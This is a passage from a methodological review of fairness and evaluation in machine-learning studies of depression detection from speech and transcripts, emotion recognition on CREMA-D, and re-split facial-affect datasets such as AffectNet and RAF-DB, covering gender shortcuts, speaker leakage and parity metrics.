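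| Raw sound, two filter layers, 2 | 0.627 → 0.600 | 0.614 → 0.635 | +0.013 | −0.035 |
| Raw sound, two filter layers, 3 | 0.679 → 0.586 | 0.553 → 0.668 | +0.126 | −0.082 |

The gap narrowed in five settings and widened in one. The advantage shifted from women to men in both settings with two filter layers. With one filter layer and the shorter schedule, men's clear advantage disappeared.

The scores for each diagnosis are more consistent than these averages. In all six settings, F1 fell for depressed women and non-depressed men. In five of the six, it rose for depressed men and non-depressed women. One would expect this pattern if the original models labeled women as depressed too readily and men too rarely. The largest change was in the last row, where F1 for depressed men rose from 0.267 to 0.598.

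DepAudioNet's overall F1 fell by about 14%, while the raw-sound models changed by between −5% and +3%. Bailey and Plumbley concluded that the skew had inflated published results, especially for models that use spectrograms. Their experiment can't fully support this, because balancing the training data also shrank it from 107 interviews to 56. The effective loss was smaller, since the original training procedure already discarded some non-depressed material to even out the labels. Training on 56 interviews with the original skew would have separated the two effects. The shortcut is also unlikely to explain the whole drop, because it does little to improve scores on the development set, which they used for all these measurements.

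That set has only 12 depressed people, seven women and five men, so detecting one more man raises the men's detection rate by 20 percentage points. It is somewhat reassuring that the direction is the same in all six settings, but they were all tested on the same 12 people, so one unusual case would affect all six results.

### Subtracting the effect of gender

The counterfactual study, from December 2025, keeps all the training interviews and tries to remove the influence of gender from the prediction instead. The researchers merged the official training and development sets into one training set of 142 people, in which 38.1% of the women and 24.1% of the men were depressed. They then trained two networks together. One estimates depression from gender alone, and the other from the voice and gender combined. For a new speaker, the final score is:

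score = log σ(g + f) − log σ(g + e)

Here g is the estimate from gender alone, f is the estimate from voice and gender, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant e, also learned in training, replaces f when the model has no information about the speaker. The score is the full prediction minus what the model would have predicted from gender alone. If a voice adds no information, f equals e and the score is zero for both women and men.

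The subtraction removes only the part of gender's influence that passes through g. The other network also receives the speaker's gender and can infer it from pitch, so f can still contain some of the same bias.

The researchers tried this on two ways of summarising a recording, STA and NetVLAD. They compared it with using equal cells of 19 people each and with data augmentation, which blends the features of similar speakers to create artificial ones. Their published scores are detailed enough to recover the counts of people in the test set.

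| Model and correction | Women flagged (of 24) | Men flagged (of 23) | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | All correct (of 47) | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, none | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 2.635 |
| STA, equal cells | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 31 | 0.958 |
| STA, augmentation | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 1.369 |
| STA, counterfactual | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 33 | 0.719 |
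| NetVLAD, none | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 38 | 1.917 |
| NetVLAD, equal cells | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 36 | 0.839 |
| NetVLAD, augmentation | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 38 | 1.369 |
| NetVLAD, counterfactual | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 39 | 0.745 |

The uncorrected models flag women as depressed two to three times as often as men, although seven women and seven men are actually depressed. This is expected if the models use gender as a shortcut. But they received each speaker's gender as an input, so they may rely on it more than a model that has to infer gender from the sound.

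The counterfactual correction has the best overall accuracy with both models, which the researchers present as evidence that it improves detection as well as fairness. The improvement is one person out of 47 in each case. With STA, the corrected model finds seven depressed people, the same number as before, but two more of them are men and two fewer are women. Disparate impact falls from 2.635 to 0.719, so the model now flags men about 1.4 times as often as women, where before it flagged women more often. This is closer to equality, but equal cells come closer still with both models. A perfect detector would have a disparate impact of 0.958 on this test set, and STA reaches exactly that figure with equal cells while missing eight of the 14 depressed people.

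### Language models and transcripts

A transcript may hint at a speaker's gender even without vocal pitch. It may mention a husband, a pregnancy or military service, and women and men may describe distress differently. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* compared two kinds of model on DAIC-WOZ transcripts. The researchers took Mental-RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on text about mental health, and trained it further on the interviews. They did not retrain GPT-4o-mini, but included one, three or five labelled example interviews in its instructions.

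Mental-RoBERTa at first detected 53% of depressed women and 39% of depressed men. The researchers then cut the data to 19 people per cell and changed the training to concentrate on whichever group had the larger error. Detection rose to 82% for women and 73% for men. However, the reported precision implies that about half the people in the later tests were depressed, compared with about 28% of the women and 18% of the men in the earlier tests. The before-and-after comparison therefore reflects both a new training method and different test data.

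GPT-4o-mini, given one example, detected 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men. Adding guidance on the language of depression and an instruction to treat people equally raised the figure for men to 78% and left the figure for women at 81%. The paper describes the original gap as statistically significant and credits the fairness instruction with making it non-significant, but its table gives the original gap a p-value of 0.070. The test also compared repeated runs on the same people, so it measures how much the results depend on the chosen examples more than how well they would hold for other speakers.

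With three examples and the fairness instruction, the detection rate was 76% for both genders, a perfect result on the study's fairness measure. But the balanced accuracies imply that the model still wrongly flagged about 38% of non-depressed men and 22% of non-depressed women. Nearly two-thirds of the men it flagged were not depressed, compared with a third of the women it flagged.

The results by race rest on much smaller numbers, and the published counts don't add up. The study reports 184 participants with a recorded race and gives two figures for each group: 9/51 for African American, 3/28 for Hispanic and 21/78 for White participants. If the figures are counts of depressed and non-depressed people, as in the study's counts by gender, they sum to 190. Elsewhere the text refers to "3 of 28" Hispanic participants, which would make the second figure the group total. The groups would then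 sum to 157, and the missing 27 people may belong to races the study does not list.

On either reading, only three Hispanic participants were depressed, so at least two of the five cross-validation test folds had no depressed Hispanic participants. Mental-RoBERTa initially detected none of the three. After training with a penalty on differences between groups, it detected all three, along with 98% of the depressed participants in each of the other two groups. The study's fairness score for Hispanic compared with White participants rose from 0.29 to 0.98. But the balanced accuracies show that this model also flagged about 85% of the non-depressed people in every group, so it treated the groups equally by labelling nearly everyone depressed.

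With one example and no special guidance, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84% for African American, 69% for Hispanic and 66% for White participants. Mental-RoBERTa, before correction, had done best on White participants. Neither fairness instructions nor more examples consistently narrowed GPT-4o-mini's gaps between groups.

In *Underneath the Numbers*, Spitale, Cheong and Gunes (2024) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Bard in late 2023. They asked each system to score transcripts on the PHQ-8 scale, using prompts that left gender out, stated it ("Consider that the participant is a female"), or included it in the descriptions of the scale. On DAIC-WOZ, ChatGPT flagged women 1.15 times as often as men when the prompt left gender out, 1.38 times when it stated gender, and 0.67 times when the scale descriptions included it. The training data and interviews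 were the same throughout, so the wording alone reversed the direction of the gap. On E-DAIC, the ratio without any mention of gender was 16.28, so the model must have flagged hardly any men.

LLaMA 2 had the most even ratios of the three, and ChatGPT classified people most accurately. Spitale and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 to judge how fair their explanations were, and got contradictory results. LLaMA 2 recommended gender-neutral language but criticised a response for using "Participant" instead of "he" or "she".

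### If depression really is more common in women

Equalising the cells makes depression equally common in women and men, which it isn't in the population. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males aged 12 and over scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 in a US national survey from August 2021 to August 2023. The female rate is 1.58 times the male rate, the same ratio as in the 142 interviews of the counterfactual study's training set, although both genders' rates there are about 2.4 times the national ones. On this view, a model that learns the skew has learned something true about depression.

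Yang and colleagues make a version of this argument, and one of their models illustrates the concern. They trained a network to keep information about depression in the voice measurements while making the speaker's gender harder to recover. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 65% for women and 63% for men, and nearly equal detection rates. Their significance tests imply that it flagged 14 of the 44 women and 20 of the 63 men. That is 32% of each group, although the true rates were 39% for women and 22% for men, so the model's predictions no longer showed the difference between them. Most of the other versions also flagged too many men.

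But a dataset may exaggerate the real difference because of how its participants were selected. Brody and Hughes found that 43.0% of females with depression had received counselling or therapy in the past year, compared with 33.2% of males. In data collected only from people in therapy, the female-to-male ratio for depression would therefore rise from 1.58 to about 2.05. The gap also varies with age. Depression rates were 26.5% for females and 12.2% for males aged 12 to 19, but 19.0% and 14.3% for those aged 20 to 39, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model that learns one adjustment for gender from a mixed-age sample will apply it to people of all ages. The survey also relies on self-report, so men may have admitted to fewer symptoms than they had.

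Developers don't have to choose between balanced training and realistic rates, because they can put the population's rates back after training. For a model trained on equal cells, where the odds of depression are even for both genders, the adjustment is:

adjusted odds = model's odds × odds of depression in the person's group

Suppose such a model detects the same evidence in a woman's voice and a man's, and gives each a 75% chance of depression, or odds of 3 to 1. Adjusting for the survey's rates lowers the chance to 36% for the woman and 25% for the man. These estimates use gender explicitly, through rates anyone can check against a survey, instead of through whatever the model learned from 31 depressed speakers.

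A clinic can decide separately whether to act on the difference. If it offers an interview to everyone above 30%, it would invite the woman and not the man, although their voices provided the same evidence. If vocal signs of depression are equally clear in both genders, that policy will miss a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. To find both at the same rate, the clinic should compare the unadjusted estimates with a single cutoff and accept that more of the men it invites will turn out not to be depressed.

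## Models that recognise the speaker instead of the depression

In DAIC-WOZ's training set, gender only weakly predicts the label. A speaker's voice can predict it perfectly if the model was trained on that speaker, because each person gave one interview and has one PHQ-8 score. The official split prevents this speaker leakage by keeping each person in one set. But most systems work on short segments of an interview, and some researchers divide those segments between training and test sets at random, so the same person can appear in both.

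Suppose each interview yields 35 segments, all given the speaker's depression label. A random 80:20 split puts about 28 of them in the training set and seven in the test set. The chance that all 35 land in the test set is practically zero, so the model has already been trained on speech from everyone it is tested on.

Such a split looks excellent on the usual demographic checks because both sets contain the same people, and so have nearly the same mix of ages, genders and severities. The sets match more closely than the AVEC 2019 organisers could manage while keeping each person in a single set.

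### The same test with and without familiar voices

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this matters. They joined every five consecutive utterances by a participant into one segment, which gave 6,545 segments from DAIC-WOZ's 189 speakers. They randomly set aside 38 speakers with 1,428 segments, and put half of each speaker's segments into a test set of 714. Then they built two training sets of 5,117 segments each:

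- Set A has all the segments from the other 151 speakers and none from the 38 test speakers.
- Set B has 4,403 of those segments plus the 714 remaining segments from the test speakers.

The test segments and the amount of training data are the same in both conditions. Only 14% of set B comes from the test speakers.

The models start from Wav2Vec 2.0 or its multilingual version, XLS-R, both of which learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. The "frozen" versions keep these features fixed, while fine-tuning adjusts them to the depression task. One Wav2Vec model uses only the network's last layer, and another combines all layers. The XLS-R model adds hand-designed voice measurements. The last column shows how often a model trained on set B correctly identified the speaker, compared with 2.63% for guessing.

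| Model | Accuracy, new voices (A) | Accuracy, familiar voices (B) | Speaker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec last layer, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Wav2Vec last layer, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| Wav2Vec all layers, frozen | 64.47% | 76.26% | 96.22% |
| Wav2Vec all layers, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R plus measurements, frozen | 57.28% | 62.32% | 8.26% |
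| XLS-R plus measurements, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

The fine-tuned last-layer model's accuracy falls by 39 percentage points when the voices are new. The XLS-R models, which can hardly distinguish the speakers, lose only five to eight points, but they were not very accurate even on familiar voices. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the models reach high accuracy by using speaker identity. The table supports this, although being able to identify speakers is not enough by itself. The frozen Wav2Vec models identify them slightly more often than the fine-tuned ones but still score about 20 points lower on familiar voices. Fine-tuning probably rearranges a model's features so that the voices it has learned as "depressed" fall on one side of the decision boundary.

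In the whole corpus, 133 of the 189 people (70.4%) are not depressed, so on a test set with that mix, always answering "not depressed" would do much better than the fine-tuned model's accuracy of 58.74%. Yeh and colleagues do not give the mix in their test set, but it can be inferred from one of their results. A variant of the XLS-R model has an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 with both training sets. A model that gives every segment the same answer would get exactly these two scores if that answer were right for 391 of the 714 segments. Always answering "not depressed" would therefore score either 54.76% or 45.24%, depending on which label is more common. The fine-tuned model beats the better constant answer by at most four points.

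Even that advantage is uncertain, because the 714 segments come from only 38 people. If predictions for the same person tend to be right or wrong together, the 58.74% result gives little more information than 22 correct answers out of 38, which has a 95% interval of 42% to 72%.

Yeh and colleagues say set B simulates repeated diagnosis, in which a clinic already has a patient's earlier recordings. But both halves of each test speaker's data come from the same interview, with the same microphone, room and mood, so a model could be recognising the recording session as well as the voice. In a real follow-up, the patient may have recovered or relapsed since the last visit. A model that had memorised the old label would then repeat it and miss the change that monitoring is meant to detect.

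### How often published studies leak

Yeh and colleagues cite published accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5% for depression detection from speech. Their own models reach that range only when tested on speakers who were also in the training data, though Yeh and colleagues do not show that the cited studies had this overlap. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, reviewed 66 papers that predict PHQ-8 scores on DAIC-WOZ. Six had the same people in training and evaluation data, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell. Only 20 reported results on a held-out test set.

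They also tested how leakage affects a model's error on new people. They held out 20% of the participants for a final test and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, dividing the data either by person or by single utterance. For a model that uses the voice, dividing by utterance instead of by person lowered the average validation error from 4.98 to 3.60 points on the 24-point scale, but raised the error on the held-out participants from 5.00 to 5.37. Predicting the average training score for everyone would have given a lower error of 5.15.

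The likely reason is that training stopped only when the validation error stopped falling. When the validation data includes speakers from the training data, memorising speakers keeps lowering that error, so training continues after the model has stopped learning anything useful about new people. Leakage had a smaller effect on transcript-based models and did not change their results on the held-out people.

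When no speaker appears in both the training and test sets, the voice often contributes little to detecting depression. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* combined three models on the official split, one each for sound, words and the timing of turns. Tuning on the development set gave the sound model a weight of zero. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* tried 72 combinations of speech network, method of combining segments, and dataset. In 24 of them, the model gave every test speaker the same answer. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers kept the stage of training with the highest test score, which leaks test information even when the split separates speakers perfectly.

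### Training a model to forget who is speaking

If identity is the problem, a developer might try to remove it from the features. One method, adversarial training, attaches two classifiers to the same features, one for depression and one for the speaker's identity. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, write the quantity to minimise as:

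total loss = depression loss − λ × speaker loss

Because of the minus sign, training favours features that make the speaker hard to identify, and λ sets how strongly. The speaker classifier is meanwhile trained to identify the speaker, so the features have to keep changing to prevent this.

Yeh and colleagues added such a classifier to all six models. In the fine-tuned last-layer model, speaker identification accuracy fell from 90.95% to 67.25%, still about 26 times the chance rate. Depression detection accuracy fell slightly for familiar voices, from 97.65% to 94.78%, and rose for new voices, from 58.74% to 62.36%. Accuracy with new voices rose by two to four points in three of the six models and fell by four to nine points in the other three. The most accurate model for new voices dropped from 70.31% to 66.57%.

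Depression accuracy can stay high while the model gets worse at identifying speakers, because confusing one depressed speaker with another doesn't cause an error on the depression task. The adversarial penalty can therefore remove many distinctions between individuals but leave the one the shortcut relies on, between voices labelled depressed in training and voices labelled not depressed.

Ravi and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ's official split, so their model could not benefit from recognising voices from training. Average F1 rose only from 0.619 to 0.646 with spectrograms and from 0.686 to 0.692 with Wav2Vec features. A measure of how well the features separate speakers fell only from 4.81 to 4.60 and from 1.56 to 1.52, respectively. They tried several values of λ and kept the best, which can account for some of an improvement this size on 35 people. They also tested on CONVERGE, a much larger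 set of Mandarin interviews, where F1 rose by 0.003 to 0.028. All CONVERGE participants are women, so it offers no evidence on gender gaps.

Another option is to start from features that reveal less about who is speaking. *ParaCalib* (2026) describes speech with a few paralinguistic dimensions, which capture how a person speaks apart from the words. When tested on how well they identify speakers in DAIC-WOZ, these features scored an AUC of about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while WavLM, a large speech network, scored 78.7%. If the test was to decide whether two randomly drawn recordings came from the same person, a method that could only tell women from men would score about 75%, so features that score 53% would also carry little usable information about gender.

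### What leakage does to a comparison between groups

Neither Yeh and colleagues nor Danylenko and Unold report results by gender or age, so what follows is an inference from how the shortcut works.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test voices and repeats their labels correctly. For the remaining voices, it is right at the rate a that it would achieve with new people. Then:

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × a

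A model might be right for 80% of new younger speakers and 50% of new older ones. If the test reuses speakers from training and the model recognises 90% of the voices in both groups, it would score 98% for younger people and 95% for older people. The gap would shrink from 30 points to three, and readers would think the model was both excellent and fair. Adding more older speakers would not help, because the model would have been trained on their voices too. Making depression equally common in every group would remove gender as a clue, but the model could still match each voice to the label it learned in training.

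Leakage can also create an accuracy gap between groups. If a model is right for 65% of new speakers in both groups but recognises 95% of the voices in one group and 75% in the other, it scores 98% and 91%, assuming it labels every recognised voice correctly. It could recognise fewer voices in the second group if those people spoke less in their interviews and so contributed fewer segments to the training set.

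### A fairness study of acted emotions

In acted speech, each actor performs several emotions, so identifying the speaker does not reveal the label. A model can still learn how a particular actor sounds when angry or neutral. Ibrahim, Ghoraba and Ghoraba (2026) tested this in *Multimodal emotion recognition using hybrid deep feature fusion under speaker-independent evaluation*, using CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences in six emotions. Their model, which uses voice and face, classified 73.54% of clips correctly with a random split and 53.12% when the test actors were not in the training data. With voice alone, accuracy fell from 54.06% to 47.10%. The effect is smaller for acted voices than in the depression interviews, but large enough to matter in a comparison between groups.

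Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, used CREMA-D to measure bias by sex, age, race and ethnicity. They split the clips 80:20, "stratified by emotion", into 5,953 for training and 1,489 for testing. This gives both sets the same mix of emotions but does not control which actors are in them. The paper does not say whether the actors were kept apart, but the clip counts show that they were not. *Beyond the Mouth* (2026) splits the same dataset by actor, and its figures include 1,148 clips from 14 actors, or 82 each. At that rate, 91 actors would have 7,462 clips, 20 more than the full set. Even allowing for those 20 missing clips, 18 actors would give at most 1,476 test clips and 19 would give at least 1,538, so a test set of 1,489 must include only some of at least one actor's clips.

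At least one actor must therefore be in both sets. Almost all of them probably are, because 1,489 is exactly a fifth of the clips, rounded up, as a random division of clips would produce. Speaker-independent versions of CREMA-D, with each speaker in one set only, were available, including one from the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Ogunnubi and colleagues report accuracies of 69% for a model called HuBERT and 62% for another called WavLM. They describe these as comparable to existing benchmarks, citing *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), but that benchmark tests on new speakers, which is harder.

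Their fairness measure, Weighted-Attribute Fairness, starts from the size of the model's error on each clip, calculated separately for each emotion. A second, smaller model learns to predict these errors from the speaker's demographic attributes and 100 features of the speech. Each attribute has the value +1 for the group they call privileged (men, white people, non-Hispanic people, or those aged 20 to 35) and −1 for everyone else. An attribute's fairness score is the weight the second model learns for it. A score of zero means the attribute has no influence, and a positive score means larger errors for the privileged group.

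The advantage of this approach is that it considers all four attributes together. On artificial data with known biases, the scores correlated at 0.82 with the true dependence between attributes and errors, compared with 0.59 for equal opportunity. On CREMA-D, the largest scores were for sex and happiness, at 0.140 for HuBERT and 0.180 for WavLM, which means larger errors for men. Errors for fear were also larger for men. For anger, disgust, sadness and neutral speech, errors were larger for women, with scores between −0.004 and −0.073. Most scores for race, ethnicity and age were below 0.08 in absolute value.

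These scores describe errors on actors whom the models had almost certainly heard before, in about 65 clips each on average. If familiarity helped everyone equally, the differences between groups could be larger for new speakers. If it helped one sex more, the difference for an emotion with a score near zero could reverse. The speech features can also carry information about sex and so absorb part of its effect, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A low score for an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally accurate across groups, and Ogunnubi and colleagues do not report accuracy for each group.

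Testing on new actors would make the comparison valid but would not make the model fairer. Estevez and colleagues kept each speaker in only one data split, and their best depression model was still wrong about women more often than about men. Models can also get equal results on new speakers without being useful. The 24 models that gave everyone the same answer would satisfy statistical parity and equal opportunity perfectly.

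*Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies* used a standard tool that keeps all of a person's clips in the same set while giving every set a similar share of depressed people. The tool could also match the sets on combinations such as "depressed woman" if there were enough people in each combination. The test sets had too few, with 23 speakers in English and 10 in Mandarin, and the researchers state that their samples cannot support claims about fairness.

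## Six facial-affect databases split again by age, gender and race

Most depression datasets have too few people to match a split on combinations of age, gender and race. Some facial datasets are far larger, such as AffectNet, which has about 290,000 photographs labelled by facial expression. *Bridging the Gap* (Hu, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2024) added age, gender and race labels to six facial datasets, split each one again into matched sets, and retrained existing models on them. *Rethinking Affect Analysis* (Hu, Kollias and colleagues, 2024) tested more models and added a second fairness measure, and a journal version followed in 2025.

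AffectNet and RAF-DB contain photographs labelled with expressions such as anger or happiness, and AffectNet also has ratings of valence and arousal. The other four datasets have labels for action units, the numbered muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System. EmotioNet and RAF-AU consist of photographs, while DISFA and GFT consist of videos.

### Faults in the old splits

AffectNet's test set is not public, so researchers test on its 3,999 validation images, and some use the same images to choose between versions of a model. Only 27 of those images show people aged 70 or over. The mix of expressions also differs from training, where happiness makes up 47% of the images, while the validation set has 500 images of nearly every expression.

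GFT's usual split has 78 people for training and 18 for testing. Everyone in GFT is between 21 and 28, but the test set has nobody aged 25 to 27 and no Asian participants, so it cannot measure how well a model works for either group.

DISFA has no official split. Researchers have used different numbers of cross-validation folds, and some have let the same person appear in both training and test data. DISFA's coders scored each movement from 0 to 5, and some researchers count a score of 1 as a movement while others don't. F1 scores on DISFA from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

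### How the new sets were made

Two labellers judged the age band, gender and race of the people in every video and in about 20,000 images from each photograph dataset. Where they agreed, their answer became the label. Hu and colleagues then trained a model on these labels and used it to label the remaining photographs, including about 93% of AffectNet's images. They do not report how often the labellers agreed or how accurate the model was.

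These labels describe how people look, and other methods give different results. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which audited AffectNet, RAF-DB and two other datasets, found about 50% more men than women. Hu and colleagues count almost equal numbers in AffectNet and 32% more women than men in RAF-DB. The audit puts under-16s at less than 5% of every dataset, but by Hu and colleagues' count, children under 10 make up 12% of AffectNet. The race categories are also unclear. Hu and colleagues' category "Indian (or Alaska Native)" resembles the US Census category for American Indians, but the Census counts people from India as Asian. *TrustSkin* (2025) avoids racial categories by estimating skin tone from the image. It found few dark skin tones in AffectNet and measurable gaps in performance between tones.

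RAF-DB is probably the most reliable of the large photograph sets for splits by race, age and gender, because it came with manual labels for all three, as *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) notes. Most datasets of this kind have no such labels.

Hu and colleagues then split each dataset into 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing, and aimed for the same shares within every expression, age band, race and gender. For valence and arousal, they first divided the valence–arousal plane into small squares, such as valence from −1 to −0.8 with arousal from −0.8 to −0.6, and treated each square as a label. They used only emotion labels assigned by people, and meant each person to appear in only one set.

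The rule that no person may appear on both sides of a split is hard to enforce for photographs. González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, list AffectNet and RAF-DB among the datasets that are not organised by person. Hu and colleagues labelled age, gender and race but not identity, so two photographs of the same person could still be on opposite sides of the split.

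For AffectNet, the counts work out as follows.

| | Old test set (3,999) | New training set (159,540) | New test set (87,710) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Aged 20–39 | 57% | 61% | 61% |
| Aged 70 or over | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Women | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Happiness | 12.5% | 46% | 46% |
| Contempt | 12.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The new sets closely match each other, and they have the same surplus of white people in their twenties and thirties as the whole dataset. The main benefit for older people is that the number of test images rises from 27 to 1,061. However, the number of training images of people aged 70 or over falls from 3,339 to 1,826. The same trade-off in RAF-DB reduces the number of training images for this age group from 366 to 234.

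### Why the rankings changed

*Bridging the Gap* retrained 22 expression models: 12 general-purpose image networks, seven published expression models and three entries from a series of competitions. F1 ranged from 51.1 to 55.5 out of 100 on the new AffectNet split with all eight expressions, and from 56.1 to 83.2 on RAF-DB, which has seven. Some models that had led on the old AffectNet split, such as DAN and MT-EffNet, fell behind, while EAC and MA-Net rose.

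Hu and colleagues attribute this to demographics, arguing that the old test images were concentrated among white people aged 20 to 39 and that the more diverse new images exposed models that treat groups unevenly. The table above does not support that explanation, since the share of white people hardly changed and the share of people aged 20 to 39 rose.

The test set became 22 times larger, growing from 3,999 images to 87,710. If a model is right 60% of the time, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way on the old set and 0.3 on the new one. Several models in these comparisons differ by less than a point, so chance could easily have decided their order on the old set.

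The mix of expressions also changed, which affects F1. Suppose a model detects 60% of contemptuous faces and wrongly labels 5% of the others as contemptuous. On the old test set, it finds about 299 true cases and raises 175 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61. On the new one, the same model finds about 799 and raises 4,319 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.25 because contempt is a much smaller share of the faces. A model that rarely predicts contempt would lose much less, so the new mix can reverse the ranking of two models without any change in how they treat older people or Black people.

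RAF-DB helps separate these effects because its mix of expressions and its demographics changed little. Happiness went from 39% to 38% of the test set, and white people from 77% to 75%. The test set grew by only 57%. Yet *Rethinking Affect Analysis* reports that DACL, the worst of the seven published models on the old split, came second on the new one, which a shift in demographics cannot explain.

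Retraining probably matters more than any of this. The two papers by Hu and colleagues use splits with identical counts, so their results should nearly agree. Below are the seven published models on eight-expression AffectNet, with their ranks and, for the new split, their F1 scores.

| Model | Old split | New split, *Bridging the Gap* | New split, *Rethinking Affect Analysis* |
|---|---|---|---|
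| POSTER++ | 1 | 2 (55.4) | 1 (55.7) |
| MT-EffNet | 2 | 5 (52.0) | 4 (53.4) |
| DAN | 3 | 7 (51.4) | 6 (52.4) |
| MA-Net | 4 | 3 (54.2) | 7 (49.4) |
| EmoGCN | 5 | 6 (51.9) | 2 (53.7) |
| EAC | 6 | 1 (55.5) | 5 (53.2) |
| DACL | 7 | 4 (52.3) | 3 (53.6) |

The two new rankings have a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They agree with each other no better than with the old ranking. The clearest case is MA-Net, which with seven expressions came second of 22 models in the earlier paper and last of 46 in the later one. Its F1 on RAF-DB fell from 77.2 to 65.2. These differences are far larger than the test set's margin of error, so they must come from how the models were trained. Neither paper reports how much results vary over repeated training runs, which would show how much of a ranking is due to chance.

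The demographic explanation is no better supported in the later paper. DAN's predictions differed more between age groups than EAC's in the earlier paper (22.5 versus 14.8 on the papers' scale), but less in the later one (15.1 versus 16.4).

### What the parity scores measure

That scale extends statistical parity to several groups and labels. Hu and colleagues compare how often a model predicts each expression for the two groups in every pair, then average over the pairs. They consider a score of 10 or below fair. These are the ranges over all models.

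| Dataset and paper | F1 | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, 7 expressions, *Bridging* | 57.1–62.4 | 1.5–2.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 1.2–2.2 |
| AffectNet, 7 expressions, *Rethinking* | 55.4–63.2 | 14.3–17.1 | 16.0–18.9 | 6.1–7.4 |
| AffectNet, 8 expressions, *Bridging* | 51.1–55.5 | 14.7–22.5 | 16.2–18.9 | 6.2–10.1 |
| AffectNet, 8 expressions, *Rethinking* | 49.4–57.2 | 14.1–18.0 | 16.4–19.0 | 5.2–7.9 |
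| RAF-DB, *Bridging* | 56.1–83.2 | 22.5–25.1 | 8.8–12.7 | 5.0–12.3 |
| RAF-DB, *Rethinking* | 63.8–78.9 | 20.8–25.1 | 8.8–12.2 | 5.1–9.4 |

On RAF-DB, the age score stays between 22.5 and 25.1 in the earlier paper while F1 varies by 27 points. If the score measured a failing of the models, we would expect good models to score differently from bad ones. More likely, the expressions in the photographs differ by age, for example because people photograph toddlers crying or laughing more often than they do pensioners. A perfect model would then fail parity, like the perfect depression detector earlier. In the later paper, the least accurate of the 47 models tested on RAF-DB has the best age score, 20.8. Hu and colleagues could have settled this by calculating the same score for the true labels as a baseline.

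In *Bridging the Gap*, AffectNet's age score is about 2 with seven expressions and 15 or more when contempt is added as an eighth. Hu and colleagues conclude that the seven-expression version is inherently fair and that the eighth class makes the task more complex and fairness harder to maintain. But contempt accounts for only 1.5% of the test images, and a label that rare can't change a parity score much unless models predict it for nearly every image. In *Rethinking Affect Analysis*, both versions score between 14 and 18, and the same seven-expression images that Hu and colleagues considered inherently fair fail for age and gender.

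The earlier scores are probably lower partly because they average the differences over the seven expressions, while the later ones add them up. Multiplying the earlier age score of 2 by seven gives 14, close to the later figures. But the same correction would raise the earlier gender scores only to about 5, not 17, so there must be another cause too. There is other evidence that the published formulas and figures don't match. *Rethinking Affect Analysis* adds a measure that compares errors, and its formula cannot give more than 28.6 with seven expressions, yet two of the age scores on RAF-DB are 28.7 and 29.6. These doubts about the scale make a fixed threshold of 10 hard to interpret.

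The error measure is still more useful than parity, at least for comparing models. For each true expression, it compares groups by the share of images that a model assigns to each label, so a model doesn't score worse just because one group smiles more. On AffectNet, the gender scores are 6 to 11 on this measure and 16 to 19 on parity, which suggests that much of the difference in predictions between women and men comes from the labels. The age scores remain high, at 14 to 18 on AffectNet and 20 to 30 on RAF-DB. The best model on RAF-DB, POSTER++, also has the lowest age score, 19.7, although its parity score of 24.5 is among the worst.

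So models seem to make different errors at different ages, which fits the sharp decline for older faces that Pahl and colleagues found. The size of the difference on RAF-DB is less certain, because its new test set has only 167 images of people aged 70 or over. Fear makes up 2.6% of the whole set, so the result for fear in that age group probably rests on about four photographs.

Neither paper reports which age group does worse. Both give an average of the groups' F1 scores, so a small group counts as much as a large one. In the later paper, POSTER++ on RAF-DB averages 74.2 over five age groups, against 78.9 for all images together. All five groups could score a little below 78.9, or four could match it and the fifth score 55.4. Hu and colleagues must have calculated the five scores to get the average, and publishing them would have been more informative than any of the fairness measures.

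The average also weakens their claim that fairness and accuracy go together. A model with a high overall F1 will nearly always have a high average over groups, because both come from the same predictions, but it can still have a wide gap between groups.

### When a group has only one person

DISFA has 27 people, each with about 9,690 frames across the left and right camera views. Dividing each new set's published frame count by 9,690 gives the number of people in it.

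| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Asian | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indian | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 3 | 9 |

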